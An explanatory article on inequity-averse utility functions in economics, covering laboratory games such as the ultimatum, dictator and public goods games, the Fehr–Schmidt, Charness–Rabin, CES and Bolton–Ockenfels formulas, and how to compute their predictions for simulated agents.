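# Inequity-averse utility functions: modelling human fairness and building it into simulated agents

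## What inequity aversion is and which experiments it was meant to explain

Inequity aversion is a willingness to give up money or some other reward to make an outcome more equitable, which in most economic models means more equal. An inequity-averse utility function values an outcome by what a person receives, minus a penalty if others receive more and a usually smaller penalty if others receive less. Economists wrote the best-known versions in the late 1990s to account for laboratory results that pure self-interest could not explain, and computer scientists have since put such formulas into learning agents and language models.

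One of those results comes from the first ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze ran in 1982. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003) recount in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* that one responder refused an offer of 1.20 German marks out of 4. The usual reading is that the responder preferred losing the money to accepting unfair treatment.

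A payoff is the money or points a player receives, before any feelings about fairness count. In this example, the responder's payoff is 1.20 marks for accepting and nothing for refusing. A utility function is a formula that scores outcomes so that the option a person chooses has the highest score. If the score were just the payoff, the responder would accept. But if the responder subtracts a penalty for each mark by which the proposer comes out ahead, the gap of 1.60 marks (2.80 against 1.20) makes refusing score higher once the penalty exceeds 0.75 per mark. The penalty is a parameter, a number in the formula that can differ from person to person. In *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2024) define a social preference as one in which the utility function includes at least one other person's payoff as well as one's own.

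To predict what several such people will do together, economists look for an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per player, where nobody could raise their own score by changing strategy while the others kept theirs. When players move in turn, economists also rule out empty threats, which a player would not want to carry out when the time came.

### The games and how people play them

The experiments pay participants real money, and many match anonymous strangers for a single encounter. Anonymous, one-time matching rules out sharing in the hope of a later favour, as someone might with a neighbour. Fehr and Charness concede that it also removes part of what makes up social relations.

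A selfish responder in the ultimatum game accepts any positive amount, and a selfish proposer, foreseeing this, offers as little as possible. People rarely play this way. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), Fehr and Schmidt pooled 875 offers and found that 71% gave the responder between 40% and 50% of the sum, while 3.8% gave less than 20%. Over half of the 875 offers came from one Slovak study that included all ten rounds of play and counted every offer below 25% as low, so the true share below 20% is, if anything, smaller than 3.8%. Almost nobody offered more than half. Responders often refused low offers, and they refused more often as offers got lower.

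The later meta-analysis by Oosterbeek and colleagues covers 75 results from 37 papers and treats each experiment as one data point. Proposers offered 40% on average, and responders refused 16% of offers. Small stakes do not explain these results. In one Indonesian experiment, the sum equalled three months of the subjects' income, and 57% of proposers still offered between 40% and 50%. Across the meta-analysis, moving from the smallest sum to the largest (relative to national income per head) lowered the offered share by less than six percentage points, though responders refused less often when more was at stake. Average offers also varied by place, from 26% among Machiguenga men in the Peruvian Amazon to 51% in a small Japanese sample.

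A proposer in the ultimatum game may be generous only for fear of refusal. The dictator game removes that motive, because the other player must take whatever the dictator gives. A selfish dictator gives nothing. Fehr and Charness put typical giving at around 20% of the money. The standard meta-analysis, Engel's *Dictator games* (2011), has a higher average of 28.3%, with 64% of dictators giving something, according to the summary in Cochard and Flage's *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (2023). Giving depends a good deal on procedure, which may account for part of the difference. Hoffman, McCabe and Smith roughly halved it with a double-blind design, in which not even the experimenter learns who gave what. Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed Engel's data in 2014 and found the results robust, except that dictators give less when they may also take money from the recipient, an effect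 Engel had not found to be significant. Cochard and Flage's own meta-analysis found that dictators leave slightly more to the other player when the two divide a loss instead of a gain. On any of these figures, dictators give clearly less than ultimatum proposers offer, so fear of refusal probably explains a good part of the apparent fairness in the ultimatum game.

Larger groups play the public goods game. Each of *n* players starts with an endowment *y* and pays some amount *g* into a common pot. Every unit in the pot returns *m* units to every player, so player *i* ends up with

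payoff of *i* = *y* − *g*ᵢ + *m* × (sum of all contributions), where 1/*n* < *m* < 1.

Because *m* is below 1, a contributor loses on each unit paid in. Because *m* is above 1/*n*, the group gains. Take four players with 10 units each and *m* = 0.4. If all pay in everything, each ends with 16; if nobody pays, each keeps 10. A lone free rider among three full contributors gets 22 and leaves the others with 12. Selfish players therefore contribute nothing. (With two players who can pay only everything or nothing, this is the prisoner's dilemma.)

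Selfishness predicts behaviour rather well here. Most of these experiments run for several rounds, and Fehr and Schmidt looked only at the last, when subjects understand the game best and have no future rounds to consider. Of 1,042 subjects in twelve sets of results, 73% contributed nothing. The share ranged from 54% to 89% across the sets, and it was lower when contributions earned a better return. In Isaac and Walker's experiments, 83% contributed nothing at *m* = 0.3 and 57% at *m* = 0.75.

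Fehr and Gächter then added a second stage. After seeing who contributed what, each player could pay to reduce the payoffs of others, at a cost smaller than the damage done. This should not change how selfish players behave. Punishing costs money and brings none back, so nobody punishes, and since everyone knows that, nobody contributes. In the experiment, which used groups of four with *m* = 0.4, roughly 80% of subjects contributed their whole endowment in the final round. The same people had mostly contributed little or nothing when they could not punish. Cooperators did most of the punishing, and free riders received most of it. The 80% comes from a single experiment, whereas the 73% rests on a dozen sets of results, but the contrast within one group of subjects is hard to dismiss.

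Two more games concern what people do with money that someone has chosen to send them. In the trust game, a trustor and a trustee start with equal endowments. The trustor may send some or all of theirs, the experimenter enlarges the transfer, and the trustee decides how much to return. A selfish trustee returns nothing, so a selfish trustor sends nothing. But in the original experiment by Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, trustors sent money and trustees returned some. Relative position seems to matter here too. When Stringhi (2026), in *Guilt and Fairness*, doubled the trustor's starting allocation, the share of trustors who chose to trust fell from 34.4% to 14.1%, and prosocial behaviour overall roughly halved. Stringhi attributes much of this to trustees' dislike of ending up behind. The gift exchange game is similar. An employer offers a fixed wage, and a worker then chooses a costly level of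 effort. Selfish workers would do the minimum whatever the wage, but real subjects respond to higher wages with more effort.

Market games add competitors to the ultimatum game. In the version with proposer competition, several proposers each offer a share at the same time, and a single responder accepts or refuses the best offer. The losing proposers get nothing. Selfish proposers should outbid one another until the responder gets the entire sum. Roth, Prasnikar, Okuno-Fujiwara and Zamir ran this game with nine proposers in the United States, Slovenia, Israel and Japan, and play reached that result within about six rounds in every country. Ultimatum offers differed between the four countries and stayed far from the selfish prediction.

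With responder competition, one proposer makes an offer, several responders decide whether they would accept it, and a random draw picks one of those who would. The selfish prediction is now reversed, with the proposer offering nothing and a responder accepting. Güth, Marchand and Rulliere had five responders compete for shares of 50 French francs. By the fifth and last round, the average offer was 15% of the sum, no offer reached 25%, and 71% of responders were willing to accept zero. Fehr and Schmidt thought it too early to treat the results of this one small study as settled, since offers were still falling when it ended. Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr later also found much more unequal offers and far fewer refusals than with a single responder.

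### Why neither altruism nor spite fits

No simple account of what people want explains all these results. Altruism, or valuing other people's payoffs, explains dictators' gifts and trustees' repayments, but not why a responder refused 1.20 marks, since the refusal also took 2.80 marks from the proposer. Spite, or valuing other people's losses, explains the refusal but not the gifts. Selfishness explains the two market games and the last rounds of public goods games, but very little else. Fehr and Charness point out that social value orientation, a measure psychologists developed, has the same problem, because it classes a person who cares about others as either cooperative or envious. One could assume that people's preferences change from game to game, but such a theory could not predict what they would do in the next game.

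The punishment experiment is the best evidence against another possible reading, that subjects act fairly only because they are inexperienced. Contributions to public goods do fall as subjects gain experience, and the meta-analysis of ultimatum games found somewhat lower offers from experienced players. But with punishment, contributions were higher from the first round and rose quickly towards full cooperation. If subjects were merely learning to be selfish, contributions should have fallen with or without punishment.

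Inequity aversion resolves the conflict by letting a person's attitude to someone else's payoff depend on who is ahead. A dictator starts ahead and gives some of the money away. A responder facing a low offer is behind, as is a contributor facing a free rider, and both will pay to reduce the other person's payoff. Fehr and Schmidt's formula models this with two parameters per person. It takes the person's own payoff and subtracts one penalty for their average shortfall and another for their average lead. Some of Fehr and Schmidt's players are purely selfish, and the rules of the game determine which type has the most influence on the outcome. In the markets, for example, no single competitor can prevent an unequal result, so even a fair-minded one has little reason to hold out.

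For the most part, different people played the different games, so the figures show only that similar populations look generous in one setting and selfish in another. Saying that "the same people" behave in all these ways overstates the puzzle. The clear exception is the public goods game, where the same people played both versions.

### Where the idea came from

Psychologists had the idea decades earlier. J. Stacy Adams, a psychologist at General Electric, set out equity theory in the 1960s. In *Toward an Understanding of Inequity* (1963), he proposed that workers compare what they put into a job (effort, training, seniority) and what they get out of it (pay, status) with what someone else, usually a co-worker, puts in and gets out. When the two do not match, they feel inequity, and the tension pushes them to correct it. Surprisingly, Adams expected this of overpaid workers too.

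Adams and Rosenbaum tested it by hiring 22 male students to conduct interviews at $3.50 an hour. They told half that they were not really qualified for such pay and the other half that they fully deserved it. The students who felt overpaid did 42% more interviews per minute. These students may only have been afraid of losing the job, so Arrowood repeated the experiment with some subjects posting their work to New York, believing that the experimenter would never see it. The overpaid subjects still produced more. Under piece rates, where every extra interview would add to the overpayment, Adams found that overpaid subjects did fewer interviews and recorded longer answers in each. He also thought people probably tolerate overpayment more easily than underpayment, since they can put it down to good fortune, though he admitted that he had no direct, reliable evidence for this.

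Equity in this sense allows unequal earnings, so a colleague who works harder and earns more causes no inequity. Fehr and Schmidt could treat the equal split as the fair one because their subjects arrive at the laboratory as equals, know nothing about each other and receive their roles at random.

*Social utility and decision making in interpersonal contexts* (Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman, 1989) provided the evidence on being ahead and being behind. Subjects imagined a dispute with another person and rated their satisfaction with a series of hypothetical dollar settlements for the two sides, from −5 to 5. (Fehr and Schmidt describe these ratings as rankings.) A formula with one term for a person's own payoff and separate terms for being ahead and being behind fitted the ratings closely. Satisfaction peaked at equality, fell steeply as the other person pulled ahead and fell gently as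 the subject did. Whether the dispute was personal or commercial, and whether the two parties got on, strongly changed how subjects felt about being ahead but did not strongly change how they felt about being behind.

Beranek, Cubitt and Gächter (2015), in *Stated and Revealed Inequality Aversion in Three Subject Pools*, repeated the exercise with 717 people in Britain, Turkey and the United States. Between 77% and 87% of each group disliked being behind at least as much as being ahead. But between 24% and 35% said they liked being ahead, so a dislike of having more is much less widespread than the average curve suggests. The ratings only weakly predicted how strongly the same people objected to being behind when they played for real money, and predicted their objection to being ahead somewhat better.

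The average curve peaks at equality and falls away in curved slopes on either side, more steeply when a person is behind than when they are ahead. Cavve, Hurlstone and Farrell trace the Fehr–Schmidt function directly to this curve in *Social Utility, Inequality Aversion, and Rank-Status*. Fehr and Schmidt kept the peak and the steeper slope for being behind, but replaced the curved sides with straight lines for simplicity.

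## Choosing a formula

A simulated agent that shares money in one game and refuses it in another needs an exact rule for weighing its own payoff against other people's. The usual starting point is the Fehr–Schmidt function. With two players, it scores an outcome for player *i* as

*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − α × max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − β × max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0),

where *x*ᵢ is the player's own payoff and *x*ⱼ is the other player's. "Max" picks the larger of the two numbers in the brackets, so the α term counts only when *i* is behind and the β term only when *i* is ahead. When the payoffs are equal, both terms are zero and the score is simply the payoff. Each person has their own α and β.

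With *n* players, the function becomes

*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − α/(*n* − 1) × Σ max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − β/(*n* − 1) × Σ max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0),

where each sum runs over all the other players. Take the public goods game in which a lone free rider ended with 22 and three contributors with 12 each. The free rider leads all three by 10, so the average lead is 10 and the score is 22 − 10β. Each contributor is 10 behind one person and level with two, which makes the average shortfall 3.33 and the score 12 − 3.33α.

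Without the division by *n* − 1, the free rider would lose 30β here and 190β in a group of twenty with the same gaps. The same β would then describe a much more fair-minded person in the larger group. Fehr and Schmidt divide by *n* − 1 so that the importance of inequality relative to a person's own payoff doesn't depend on group size. Dividing also makes each other person matter less as the group grows. If someone takes a unit from the free rider, each contributor's score rises by α/3, compared with α in a two-player game.

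### The parameters as prices

When a person who is ahead gives the other player a dollar, the giver's payoff falls by 1 and their lead shrinks by 2, so their score changes by 2β − 1. At β = 0.5 the change is zero, and the person is indifferent. Above 0.5 they would rather give, at least until the payoffs are equal.

For α, the relevant trade is paying to reduce someone else's payoff. A person who is behind pays $1 to cut the other player's payoff by *d* dollars. The gap shrinks by *d* − 1, since the payer has also lost a dollar, and the score changes by α(*d* − 1) − 1. That is zero when

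*d* = (1 + α)/α.

A person with α = 4 will pay $1 to cut the other person's payoff by $1.25. With α = 1 the cut has to be at least $2, and with α = 0.5 at least $3. However large α gets, nobody pays $1 for a cut of less than $1, because that would leave them further behind.

In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, someone who would pay to narrow a $10 gap would pay at the same rate to narrow a $1,000 gap. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that this may not be fully realistic, and some choices in dictator games suggest that the utility function is curved rather than linear.

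### Which values are allowed

Fehr and Schmidt require β to be at least 0 and less than 1, and α to be at least as large as β.

The lower limit on β excludes people who enjoy being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believed that such people exist but left them out because they have virtually no influence on the equilibrium in the games analysed. Beranek and colleagues later found many such people in their rating study. The upper limit excludes people who would throw away a dollar to be less far ahead. Doing so shrinks the lead by 1 and changes the score by β − 1, so nobody would do it unless β were at least 1.

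The condition that α is at least β excludes people who mind being ahead more than being behind. Fehr and Schmidt justify it as a form of loss aversion, the well-documented tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. They set no upper limit on α, and think, based on behaviour in bargaining and public goods games, that at least some people have values as high as 4.

Published estimates often break these rules. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) covers 289 estimates of the two parameters from 40 articles. α was zero or negative in 57 of 145 cases, and β was zero or negative in 21 of 144. Where an article estimated both, α was larger in only 57 of 140 pairs. Most of the estimates describe whole groups of subjects, and the raw counts give noisy and precise estimates equal weight, so they don't show that 60% of people mind being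 ahead more than being behind. But they are at odds with the rating study, where the large majority fitted the rule. Anyone fitting the function to real choices would do better to leave the restrictions off and check whether the estimates satisfy them.

### Two weights on the other person's payoff

Multiplying out the brackets for two players gives an equivalent form:

- when behind, *U*ᵢ = (1 + α)*x*ᵢ − α*x*ⱼ
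- when ahead, *U*ᵢ = (1 − β)*x*ᵢ + β*x*ⱼ

In both cases the score is a weighted sum of the two payoffs, with weights that add up to 1. The weight on the other person's payoff is −α when an inequity-averse person is behind, so they want the other to have less, and β when they are ahead, so they want the other to have more.

Many papers work with the weights directly, and some then use α for the weight itself, which reverses its sign. In Fehr and Charness, for example, an inequity-averse person has a negative α. They report an average α of −0.533 from one version of Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis, while the December 2022 version gives 0.467. Both values mean that people on average dislike being behind. Fehr and Charness also limit the weight to between −1 and 1, which excludes the person with α = 4 above, whose weight is −4.

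In the table, α and β have the signs that Fehr and Schmidt gave them.

| Type | α | β | Weight on the other when behind | Weight on the other when ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altruistic | negative | positive | positive | positive |
| Spiteful | positive | negative | negative | negative |
| Inequity-averse | positive | positive | negative | positive |
| Inequality-seeking | negative | negative | positive | negative |

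Papers differ in their names for these preferences as well as in their signs. Nunnari and Pozzi use "altruistic" only for a negative α with β at zero, and call the pattern that the table lists as altruistic "efficiency concerns". Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, call inequity aversion "difference aversion" and spite "competitive" preferences. They write the weight when behind as σ and the weight when ahead as ρ, which avoids giving α a second meaning.

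The choice between three outcomes shows how much the weights matter. Each pair lists a person's own payoff first and the other player's second.

| Outcome | Selfish | Inequity-averse (α = 0.5, β = 0.6) | Altruistic (weight 0.3 behind, 0.5 ahead) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 5 | **5** | 5 |
| (7, 2) | **7** | 4 | 4.5 |
| (4, 9) | 4 | 1.5 | **5.5** |

The inequity-averse score is 7 − 0.6 × 5 = 4 for (7, 2) and 4 − 0.5 × 5 = 1.5 for (4, 9), so this person chooses the equal split, (5, 5), which scores 5. The altruist's score for (4, 9) is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.5, so this person prefers it to the equal split, giving up one unit to let the other have four more. The selfish person chooses (7, 2). A spiteful person would too, so a single choice like this cannot tell the two apart.

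If a programmer took α = 0.5 from a paper that uses Fehr and Schmidt's signs and entered it as a weight of +0.5, the score of (4, 9) in this example would rise from 1.5 to 6.5. This sign error would make the agent seek out the outcome it was supposed to dislike most.

### Charness–Rabin: the total and the worst-off

The altruist's weights fit a formula that Charness and Rabin proposed after experiments in which about half the subjects made small sacrifices to help someone already better off. They first define what a disinterested observer might want for the group:

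*W* = δ × (lowest payoff) + (1 − δ) × (total of all payoffs).

A person's score then mixes this with their own payoff:

*U*ᵢ = (1 − λ) × *x*ᵢ + λ × *W*.

Both parameters lie between 0 and 1. λ measures how much the person cares about the group, and δ measures how much of that concern goes to whoever has least. At δ = 1 only the worst-off person counts, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls, and at δ = 0 only the group's total counts.

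With two players this again reduces to two weights. A person who is behind is the worst-off of the two, so the other's payoff enters only through the total. When the person is ahead, the other is the worst-off and counts twice. After rescaling so that the weights add up to 1, the weight on the other is

- λ(1 − δ) / (1 + λ(1 − δ)) when behind
- λ / (1 + λ(1 − δ)) when ahead.

With λ about 0.71 and δ = 0.4, these weights are 0.3 and 0.5, matching the altruist in the table. Raising λ raises both weights. Raising δ raises the weight when ahead and lowers it when behind, because more of the concern goes to the poorer of the two.

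Charness and Rabin's formula does not divide by the number of players. Fehr and Schmidt (2006) point out in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism* that the balance between its terms therefore shifts with group size, so values of λ and δ fitted to pairs may not suit a group of ten.

An altruist never gives up payoff to hurt anyone, because neither weight can be negative. Choosing (3, 3) over (4, 9) means giving up 1 to reduce the other player's payoff by 6, which is roughly what a responder does by refusing a low offer. The inequity-averse person from the table scores (4, 9) at 1.5 and (3, 3) at 3, so they choose (3, 3). The altruist scores them at 5.5 and 3, so they choose (4, 9).

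Charness and Rabin added reciprocity to deal with this. In their two-player version, a third parameter θ is subtracted from both weights if the other player has "misbehaved". With θ = 0.6, the altruist's weight when behind falls from 0.3 to −0.3, so (4, 9) scores 2.5 and the altruist prefers (3, 3). The same person can therefore be generous to a stranger and vindictive to a cheat, which Fehr and Schmidt's function allows only if the cheat is also richer.

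A formula that accounts for misbehaviour needs a definition of it. In their full model, Charness and Rabin infer how much each player cares about the group from what that player does, and compare it with a standard of decent behaviour. They don't see fitting experimental data as this version's main use. Fehr and Schmidt left intentions out of their function for a similar reason. The leading model of intentions at the time, by Rabin alone, made a player's score depend on beliefs about why others had acted. It also covered only two-player games in which both move at once, whereas Fehr and Schmidt wanted to analyse markets and groups.

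### The CES function

The formulas so far treat equality as a sharp corner, where the weight on the other person suddenly changes. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, which economists borrowed from the theory of consumer choice, replaces the corner with a smooth curve. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, write it, with *c* here for the curvature parameter, as

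*U* = (*a* × own^*c* + (1 − *a*) × other^*c*)^(1/*c*),

where *a* runs from 0 to 1 and *c* is at most 1. The share parameter *a* measures selfishness. The curvature *c* measures how much the person minds an uneven split, and it determines how strongly giving responds to its price.

Several familiar types are special cases. With *a* = 1 the person is selfish. With *a* = 0.5 and *c* = 1 the person wants the largest total, whoever gets it. As *c* falls towards minus infinity, the score approaches the lower of the two payoffs, and the person wants an equal split even when that greatly reduces the total. Andreoni and Miller had 176 economics students divide tokens that were worth different amounts to the two players. Forty students kept everything, 25 equalised the payoffs exactly, and 11 gave each token to whoever could get more money for it. These exact cases made up 43% of the sample, and Andreoni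 and Miller fitted intermediate CES functions to the rest.

In the three-way choice above, a person with *a* = 0.5 and *c* = −2 scores (4, 9) at 5.17 and prefers it to the equal split. At *c* = −3 the score drops to 4.90, and the person prefers the equal split. Someone with a CES utility function may therefore choose equality, but only out of concern for whoever has less. A gain for the other player never lowers the score, so the person always prefers (4, 9) to (3, 3).

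Andreoni and Miller's own data show that some people give up money to reduce another player's payoff. In one session, 34 students received fixed numbers of tokens and chose how much a token was worth to both players, from 0 to 10 cents. If a student held 10 tokens and the other player held 130, they would get $1 and $13 at 10 cents a token, or $0.60 and $7.80 at 6 cents. Eight students (23%) chose less than the maximum at least once when they had fewer tokens than the other player.

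The same data are hard to explain with the Fehr–Schmidt function. With 10 tokens against 130, the score is the token value times (10 − 120α), so the function predicts that anyone with α above 0.083 will set the value at zero, leaving both players with nothing. Only one of the 34 students ever chose zero, and 88% of all choices were at the maximum. One possible reason, which Charness and Rabin would point to, is that the other player had done nothing wrong.

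Cox, Friedman and Gjerstad (2005), in *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness*, changed the CES function so that it can represent paying to hurt. Their version is

*U* = (own^*c* + θ × other^*c*) / *c*,

where θ stands for the person's emotional state, rises with kind treatment and may be negative. (This θ is different from Charness and Rabin's, and Cox and colleagues write the curvature as α, a third use of that letter.) They dropped the outer exponent 1/*c*, which causes trouble when the sum in the brackets is negative.

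A negative θ makes the weight on the other person negative whether that person is richer or poorer, so anger determines whether they get hurt and relative position affects only how much. Oddly, when *c* is below 1, an angry person will pay more to destroy a dollar of the other's money when ahead than when behind.

### Bolton–Ockenfels: one's own share

Ockenfels and Bolton (2000), in *ERC* (short for equity, reciprocity and competition), base their theory on a person's relative standing in the whole group. In what economists call the Bolton–Ockenfels function, the score depends on two things:

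*U*ᵢ = *U*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ), where *s*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ / (total of all payoffs), or 1/*n* if the total is zero.

This defines a family of functions. If the share stays the same, more money never lowers the score. If the payoff stays the same, the score peaks at a share of 1/*n* and falls at an increasing rate on either side. These conditions don't make being behind worse than being ahead, so a modeller who wants that has to add it.

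One simple member of the family for two players is *x*ᵢ − 30 × (*s*ᵢ − ½)². It gives (5, 5) a score of 5, (7, 2) a score of 4.7 and (4, 9) a score of 2.9, so a person with this utility function prefers (5, 5), as the inequity-averse person in the table does. They also prefer (3, 3), which scores 3, to (4, 9), so they will give up some of their own payoff to reduce that of someone who is ahead.

Using shares causes its own problems, and Fehr and Schmidt describe two of them in their 2006 survey. The first arises when a dictator may either give the other player money or take some, so that the two payoffs always add up to zero. The function defines each share as one half whatever the dictator does, which implies that every dictator takes as much as possible. The economist Colin Camerer raised the second problem with a variant of the ultimatum game in which refusing an offer leaves both players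 with 10% of what the proposer suggested. A responder offered 1 out of 10 gets 0.1 by refusing, which is also a tenth of the total, so a Bolton–Ockenfels responder accepts the larger payoff. A Fehr–Schmidt responder refuses if α exceeds 0.125, because refusing shrinks the gap from 8 to 0.8.

The formulas also respond differently to the size of the stakes. If all the payoffs in the three-way choice were ten times larger, the simple function above would give (70, 20) a score of 67.7 and (50, 50) only 50, so the fair-minded person would make the greedy choice. A Fehr–Schmidt player makes the same choice at any scale. In the ultimatum experiments, higher stakes made responders refuse less often but barely changed the offers, and neither function fits this pattern well.

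| Function | What the score depends on | Can a person pay to hurt someone? |
|---|---|---|
| Fehr–Schmidt | own payoff, average shortfall, average lead | Yes, if the other is richer |
| Charness–Rabin | own payoff, total, lowest payoff | No |
| Charness–Rabin with reciprocity | the same, plus how others have behaved | Yes, if the other has misbehaved |
| CES | own payoff and the other's, on a curve | No |
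| Cox and colleagues' CES | the same, plus an emotional state | Yes, if angry enough |
| Bolton–Ockenfels | own payoff, own share of the total | Yes, if one's own share is below average |

### Three or more players

In two-player games, the Fehr–Schmidt and Bolton–Ockenfels functions often give similar predictions. With three players they can disagree, for example about whether the first player prefers payoffs of (10, 10, 10) to (10, 15, 5). The first player gets 10 out of a total of 30 in both, so a Bolton–Ockenfels player is indifferent. A Fehr–Schmidt player prefers the equal payoffs, because being 5 behind one person and 5 ahead of another lowers the score by 2.5α + 2.5β. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.6, it falls from 10 to 7.25. A Charness–Rabin player also prefers the equal payoffs, because the unequal ones reduce the lowest payoff from 10 to 5 without changing the total.

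The difference becomes stranger when the first player's share is below average. With payoffs of (10, 5, 30), the first player has less than a third of the total, so a Bolton–Ockenfels player in this position would gain from a cut to anyone else's payoff, including the payoff of the person with 5. A Fehr–Schmidt player would want to raise the 5 and lower the 30. In the public goods game with punishment, a Bolton–Ockenfels contributor should not care whether a fine of a given size falls on the free rider or on a fellow contributor. Free riders received most of the punishment in that experiment, so Fehr–Schmidt's pairwise comparison looks closer to what people do.

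But the Fehr–Schmidt function is also limited, because it counts only the gaps between a person and each of the others and ignores gaps among those others. Suppose the first player has 10 and must choose whether the other two get 4 each, or 1 and 7. The average lead is 6 either way, so a Fehr–Schmidt player is indifferent. A Bolton–Ockenfels player is also indifferent, because the total is 18 in both cases. Only a Charness–Rabin player prefers 4 each, because it helps the worst-off. In their three-player games, Charness and Rabin found that subjects cared how money was distributed among other people. An agent that divides money among others would therefore need something like their term for the lowest payoff, whichever formula it uses for its own payoff.

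## Working out what the formula predicts in each game

To predict what players with given values of α and β will do, one replaces every payoff with its Fehr–Schmidt score and looks for an equilibrium. When players move in turn, starting from the last move is easiest, since earlier players anticipate it. Fehr and Schmidt worked through five games this way: the ultimatum game, its two market versions, and the public goods game with and without punishment.

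### The ultimatum game

Let the sum be 1, so that an offer *s* is the responder's share and the proposer keeps 1 − *s*. A responder who accepts less than half ends up behind by (1 − *s*) − *s* = 1 − 2*s*, so accepting scores *s* − α(1 − 2*s*). Refusing scores 0, because both players get nothing. Accepting is at least as good when

*s* ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold, the smallest share this responder will accept. It is 1/4 for α = 0.5, 1/3 for α = 1 and 4/9 for α = 4. The threshold stays below one half however large α gets.

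An offer above half puts the responder ahead, and accepting it gives a utility of *s* − β(2*s* − 1). This is positive for any β below 1, so the responder accepts. The responder could remove the lead by refusing, but would give up the larger share of the money.

The proposer leads by 1 − 2*s* if the responder accepts, and scores

(1 − *s*) − β(1 − 2*s*) = (1 − β) + (2β − 1)*s*.

If β is above 0.5, the proposer's utility rises with *s* up to half, so the proposer offers half even to a responder who would accept less. If β is below 0.5, it falls with *s*, so the proposer offers the least that the responder will accept, which is a third when the responder has α = 1. At exactly 0.5, the proposer is indifferent between the two. Nobody offers more than half, because that would cost the proposer money and leave them with less than the responder.

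Proposers rarely know the other player's α, so they must weigh the money they keep against the risk of refusal. Suppose that a fraction *p* of responders have α = 1 and the rest accept anything. A selfish proposer can offer almost nothing and keep nearly the whole sum with probability 1 − *p*, or offer a third and keep two thirds for certain. Offering a third pays better once *p* is above 1/3, so a minority of such responders is enough to make selfish proposers offer substantial shares. With the mix of types that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, a selfish proposer does best by offering a third.

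### The dictator game

A dictator has the same score as a proposer, (1 − β) + (2β − 1)*s*, but the recipient cannot refuse. A dictator with β below 0.5 therefore gives nothing, and one with β above 0.5 gives exactly half.

Real dictators often give an amount between nothing and half. In an experiment by Forsythe, Horowitz, Savin and Sefton, about 60% did so, 20% gave nothing and 20% gave half. Early data from Andreoni and Miller were closer to the prediction, with about 40% at each extreme and 20% in between. Fehr and Schmidt accept that these results clearly refute the prediction.

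The penalty for being ahead grows in proportion to the lead, so each dollar the dictator gives away changes the score by the same amount. If the first dollar is worth giving, so is every other dollar up to the equal split. To let the dictator stop partway, Fehr and Schmidt propose a penalty that grows faster as the lead widens, so that the first dollar given reduces it more than the last.

They did not commit to a particular curve. A simple one is *k* times the square of the lead, which makes the score (1 − *s*) − *k*(1 − 2*s*)². For *k* above 1/4, the best gift is

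*s* = 1/2 − 1/(8*k*),

which is 25% of the sum for *k* = 0.5 and 37.5% for *k* = 1. But this dictator never gives exactly half, since the square of a very small lead is negligible while the money still counts. Fehr and Schmidt raise the same objection to the Bolton–Ockenfels function, whose penalty also vanishes close to equality. In the two experiments, between 20% and 40% of dictators gave exactly half.

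Combining the two penalties as β × lead + *k* × lead² allows all three kinds of behaviour. Anyone with β of at least 0.5 gives half, someone with β = 0.3 and *k* = 0.25 gives 30%, and a selfish person gives nothing. However, *k* depends on the units. A *k* of 0.5 for a sum of 1 is equivalent to 0.05 for a sum of $10, and if a programmer leaves it at 0.05 when the sum rises to $100, the agent will give away a larger share. Fehr and Schmidt argue that their main results for the other games still hold with a curved penalty.

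The trustee in a trust game is in much the same position as a dictator. Suppose both players start with 10, the trustor sends all of it, and the experimenter triples the transfer, so the trustee has 40 and the trustor 0. With the linear formula, a trustee with β above 0.5 returns 20, which leaves both with 20, and one with β below 0.5 returns nothing. A selfish trustor should send the money if the chance that the trustee will return 20 is above 1/2. A trustor with α = 0.5 needs a chance above 3/4, because a selfish trustee would leave them with nothing and 40 behind, and a trustor with α = 1 needs a chance above 5/6. People who strongly dislike being behind should therefore be less willing to trust.

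### The public goods game

A player who puts one more unit into the pot pays 1 and gets back *m*. Everyone else also gets *m*, so the contributor falls by 1 relative to each of them. If the contributor was ahead of all the others, the average lead shrinks by 1, which is worth β. This is the most that contributing can do for someone's sense of fairness, since for anyone already behind it makes matters worse. At best, then, the score changes by

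*m* + β − 1.

A player for whom *m* + β is below 1 contributes nothing, whatever the others do. To contribute, a player needs β above 0.7 when *m* = 0.3, but only above 0.25 when *m* = 0.75. This fits Isaac and Walker's finding that fewer people free-rode when the pot paid more.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If four players have 10 units each, with *m* = 0.5 and α = β = 0.6 for everyone, each gets 20 when all four contribute everything. A player who kept their 10 units would get 25 while the others got 15, for a utility of 25 − 0.6 × 10 = 19. Nobody gains by deviating, so full cooperation is an equilibrium.

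If a selfish player who contributes nothing replaces one of them, the three contributors get 15 each and the free rider gets 25. Each contributor is 10 behind the free rider and level with the other two, for a utility of 15 − 0.6 × 10/3 = 13. A contributor who stops gets 20, level with the free rider and 10 ahead of each of the other two, for a utility of 20 − 0.6 × 20/3 = 16. That is higher than 13, so the contributor stops. The remaining two then have even more reason to stop, and contributions fall to zero.

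Raising β does not sustain cooperation here. The same comparison with general values shows that a contributor keeps contributing only if α is below 2β − 1.5, which is smaller than β when β is below 1. Fehr and Schmidt's rule that α is at least β therefore excludes anyone who would keep contributing. Without that rule, a person with α = 0.2 and β = 0.9 would continue, but the group would need three such people.

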